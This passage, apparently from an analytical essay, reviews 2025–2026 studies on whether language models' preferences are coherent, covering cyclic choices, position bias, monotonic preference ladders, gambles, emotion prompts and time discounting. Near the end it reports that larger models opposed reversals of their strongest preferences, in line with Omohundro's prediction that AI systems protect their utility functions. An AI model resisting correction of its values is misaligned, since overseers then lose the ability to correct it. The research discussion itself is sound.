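The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen options formed a cycle. The figure was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models become more capable.

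They also found that larger models gave more decisive answers, and took this as a sign of completeness. The evidence is weak, because a model that must answer A or B can't say that it is unable to compare them. Thornley's test for preferential gaps would be more informative.

### Fewer cycles or less noise?

A low rate of cycles can mean that a model has strong preferences, rather than that it is unusually consistent. Suppose two models each have a fixed utility function, but their choices are partly random.

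| Model | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C | Answers that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preferences | 64% | 64% | 76% | 20% |
| Strong preferences | 85% | 85% | 97% | 4% |

Neither model's underlying preferences are cyclic, but the second model's choices contain fewer cycles because its options are further apart in utility. So if more capable models have stronger preferences, their choices will contain fewer cycles, even if less capable models' underlying rankings are just as orderly.

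Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found both trends. Nothing happens to a model when it answers questions about kayaks and world poverty. To address this weakness, they had each of 20 models choose one of two tasks and then start doing it. One experiment used the kind of questions people post on Quora, and another used professional tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations.

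The researchers sorted 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and had each model choose between the two questions in every possible pair within each group, for a total of 900 pairs and 2,400 trios. More capable models had fewer cyclic trios. The correlation between a model's score on an index of general capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67, so capability accounted for about 45% of the variation. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51.

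Some of the cycles came from the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally preferred work tasks about 257 times as often as the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pick the second about 40 times as often as the first. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller order biases on average.

If the options are shown in random order, a model that always picks the first one will produce cycles as often as a coin flip would. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would pick the same position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally good. For the Quora questions, the correlation fell to −0.60 among the 14 remaining models. This was still statistically significant, but one based only on the models' rank order was not. For the work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be due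 to chance. Dropping a third of the models makes any trend harder to detect, so these results don't show that the trend is absent.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model by arranging its options. But if we want to know whether its choices reflect a stable ranking, we should remove the effect of position first, since a model can have both a stable ranking and a position bias.

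Choosing and starting a task is also only one kind of behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, even the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that Yamin and co-authors (2026) found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences, and that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that offering models outcomes they preferred did not reliably make them work better.

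### Seven-step ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of options shows much about a model's values. They tested whether models respond sensibly when an option gets better. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a village well that is usually dry to one that supplies clean water all year.

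Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 ladders. Ajayi and colleagues kept 100, all of which GPT-5.5 had put in the intended order. The check on whether each step changed only the intended feature was inconclusive for 115 of the 146, but these ladders could still be kept if they passed the other checks.

Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the two options in each order half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over one fixed statement. If the well gets better and the alternative stays the same, the model should choose the well at least as often, so a curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

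| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Writing out a train of thought before answering made preferences much more coherent in all three GPT-5.4 models, but it made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM's preferences became less coherent. The evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent therefore comes mainly from one family of models.

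Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the 20 models Wang and colleagues tested, passed on 60.0% of its curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to copy larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, but they did not test this.

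When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time. This makes a fall in the curve harder to explain by shifting rankings like those of Jim's adviser. Any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality. If a model with such a mixture always chooses step 5 over step 4, it must therefore choose step 5 over a fixed statement at least as often as it chooses step 4 over that statement. A real fall from step 4 to step 5 would then rule out shifting rankings, even if the model still chose both steps over the statement more than half the time.

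However, a flat curve passes the test. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% of all its curves showed a statistically significant rise, so at least 22% must have passed without one. A flat curve can be sensible, since a model could reasonably prefer saving a child's life to any improvement in a well. But a curve that stayed flat at 50% would also pass, even though it could be a sign of incomplete preferences. If the model always preferred the better well in direct comparisons, a curve flat at 50% would suggest that it couldn't compare either well with the alternative.

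Ajayi and colleagues also compared topics. On average across the models with reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The comparison is tentative because it uses four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and only one about religion.

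### How often chance would fail the test

Requiring seven measured percentages never to fall is very strict, because random variation alone can produce a fall. If a model's true probability of choosing a step rises steadily from 20% at the bottom of the ladder to 80% at the top, and its 20 answers at each step are independent, the measured curve will pass only about 19% of the time.

More decisive models can fail by chance too. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing each step, its measured curve will pass about 31% of the time, whereas at 100% it will always pass. A change that makes a model's answers less variable can therefore raise its score a lot without making its underlying preferences more orderly, and reasoning might be such a change.

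These calculations probably exaggerate the problem for this experiment. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. A model then tends to give the same answer each time, so ten answers to the same prompt vary less than ten independent answers would. If they didn't vary at all, sampling noise couldn't cause any falls. A constant preference for the first option wouldn't cause any either, because asking in both orders would cancel it out.

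So sampling noise could explain most of the failures or almost none, depending on how much the answers varied. Ajayi and colleagues describe how to check this by repeatedly simulating each curve from its measured percentages, but they report no results from it. Until someone runs that check, we can't treat the 41.4% of curves on which GPT-5.4 with reasoning failed as an estimate of how often its preferences are inconsistent.

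### How both results can be true

Even if every failure were real, a model could have few cycles and many failed ladders. Suppose a model chooses the seven steps of a ladder over a fixed statement 10%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the time. It prefers step 4 to the statement, the statement to step 5, and step 5 to step 4, which is a cycle. This is the only cycle among the 21 trios made up of two steps and the statement, but it is enough to make the whole ladder fail.

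If every failed curve for GPT-5.4 with reasoning contained one such cycle, about 2% of these trios would be cyclic. The true figure could be lower, because a fall from 90% to 85% fails the test without creating a majority cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar rate, under 1%, for the largest models in their study.

Their trios were also easier to rank consistently. Options picked at random from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid impact usually differ greatly in value, whereas neighbouring steps of a ladder are close by design. A model can rank most things reliably and still be inconsistent about small differences, as people often are.

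The disagreement about capability is harder to settle. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models ranging from very weak to very strong, while Ajayi and colleagues compared fewer models and drew much of their evidence from the GPT-5.4 family. More capable models may have stronger preferences between very different options without being more careful about similar ones. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so these experiments don't show whether the trend has continued.

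### Gambles, moods and prices

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. This result comes from a different kind of test than Ajayi and colleagues used, and it supports their finding about reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lotteries values closer to the average utility of their prizes.

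With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B accepted a gamble almost exactly when its expected winnings exceeded the guaranteed sum. But when Tak and colleagues prompted it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled, and when they prompted it to feel anger, it accepted some gambles with expected winnings below the guaranteed sum. Its choices under each prompt might fit some utility function, but a function fitted to its choices without an emotion prompt would predict its choices badly under fear or anger.

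Qwen3-4B also made an error that a trader could exploit. It set a lower price for selling an item than for buying it, whereas people usually set a higher one. If it would pay $10 for a mug and then sell it for $8, a trader could sell it the mug, buy it back, and make $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to set modest selling prices. The prices were hypothetical, so nobody has shown that the model would keep trading after the loss became apparent.

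### Money now or money later

Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and various sums up to five years later, to find the later sum that each model treated as equal to the $1,000. Suppose that sum is $1,500 after one year. An agent with a constant discount rate would then require about $7,600 after five years, because the sum grows by half each year. Under the hyperbola that psychologists use, it would require only $3,500.

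GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and a constant discount rate badly. The hyperbolic curve fitted more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so this trend describes only the models whose answers did.

If a model acted on the hyperbola in this example, it would plan to take $1,400 in five years over $1,000 in four, then abandon that plan and take the $1,000 when it became available. But one option in these experiments was always $1,000 now, and nobody tested the model again four years later.

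Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. The models' value of k in the hyperbola was below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, as is usual for the questionnaire used, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to a typical person and at least $87 to a model. Writing out their reasoning made one small model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient.

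Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, a pattern that no ordinary form of impatience would produce, whereas the larger Qwen3-8B required more, as people do.

Some apparent preferences about time are failures of reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but a version of Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

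### Would a model keep to its plan?

When a model's choices between sooner and later rewards look inconsistent, it may be imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, and a model has no obvious use for $1,000, so its answer may be a prediction of what a person would say. Similarly, when Tak and colleagues told models to feel an emotion, the models reasoned about how the emotion ought to affect a choice, and often exaggerated its effect. Simple imitation doesn't explain why models discount future rewards so much less steeply than people do, though they might be imitating financial advice instead of ordinary behaviour.

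The answers may also vary from one trial to the next. A model that takes the later sum on Monday and the earlier one on Thursday might have given the same two answers if we had asked it twice on Monday.

The discounting experiments by Mazeika, Rios-Sialer, Tak and their colleagues don't compare a model's plan with its later choice, so they can't show whether models are time-inconsistent.

Such a test would need care, because a model doesn't wait between conversations as a person does. Its later self is the same program with a different prompt, which might include a new date and a record of the plan. Choices about work would make a better test than choices about money, as they did in the experiments on people. Wang and colleagues found that models avoided longer versions of tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, more than longer versions of creative ones. A researcher could ask a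 model to choose between 20 conversions on Thursday and 30 on Friday, then tell it that Thursday had come and let it choose again before doing the work. She would also need to repeat the first question with the same date, to measure how much the model's answers vary anyway.

Mazeika and colleagues studied how models rate futures in which their own preferences have changed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. This fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions, but Mazeika and colleagues note it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

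### Budgets and prices

Mazeika and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which language models made rational choices in small tasks, such as dividing a budget. Passing a test of the generalised axiom of revealed preference would not show that a model's demand curves slope down, since a buyer of Giffen goods can pass it too. A researcher would have to change one price and nothing else in the prompt to test whether they do.

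A researcher testing a model's preferences would have to shuffle the options. Suppose she lists the bundles the model can afford with $10, starting with the one that contains the most apples, and the model always picks the first. It buys ten apples when they cost $1 each and five when they cost $2. Its demand curve slopes down and its choices fit a utility function, though it has responded only to the order of the list.
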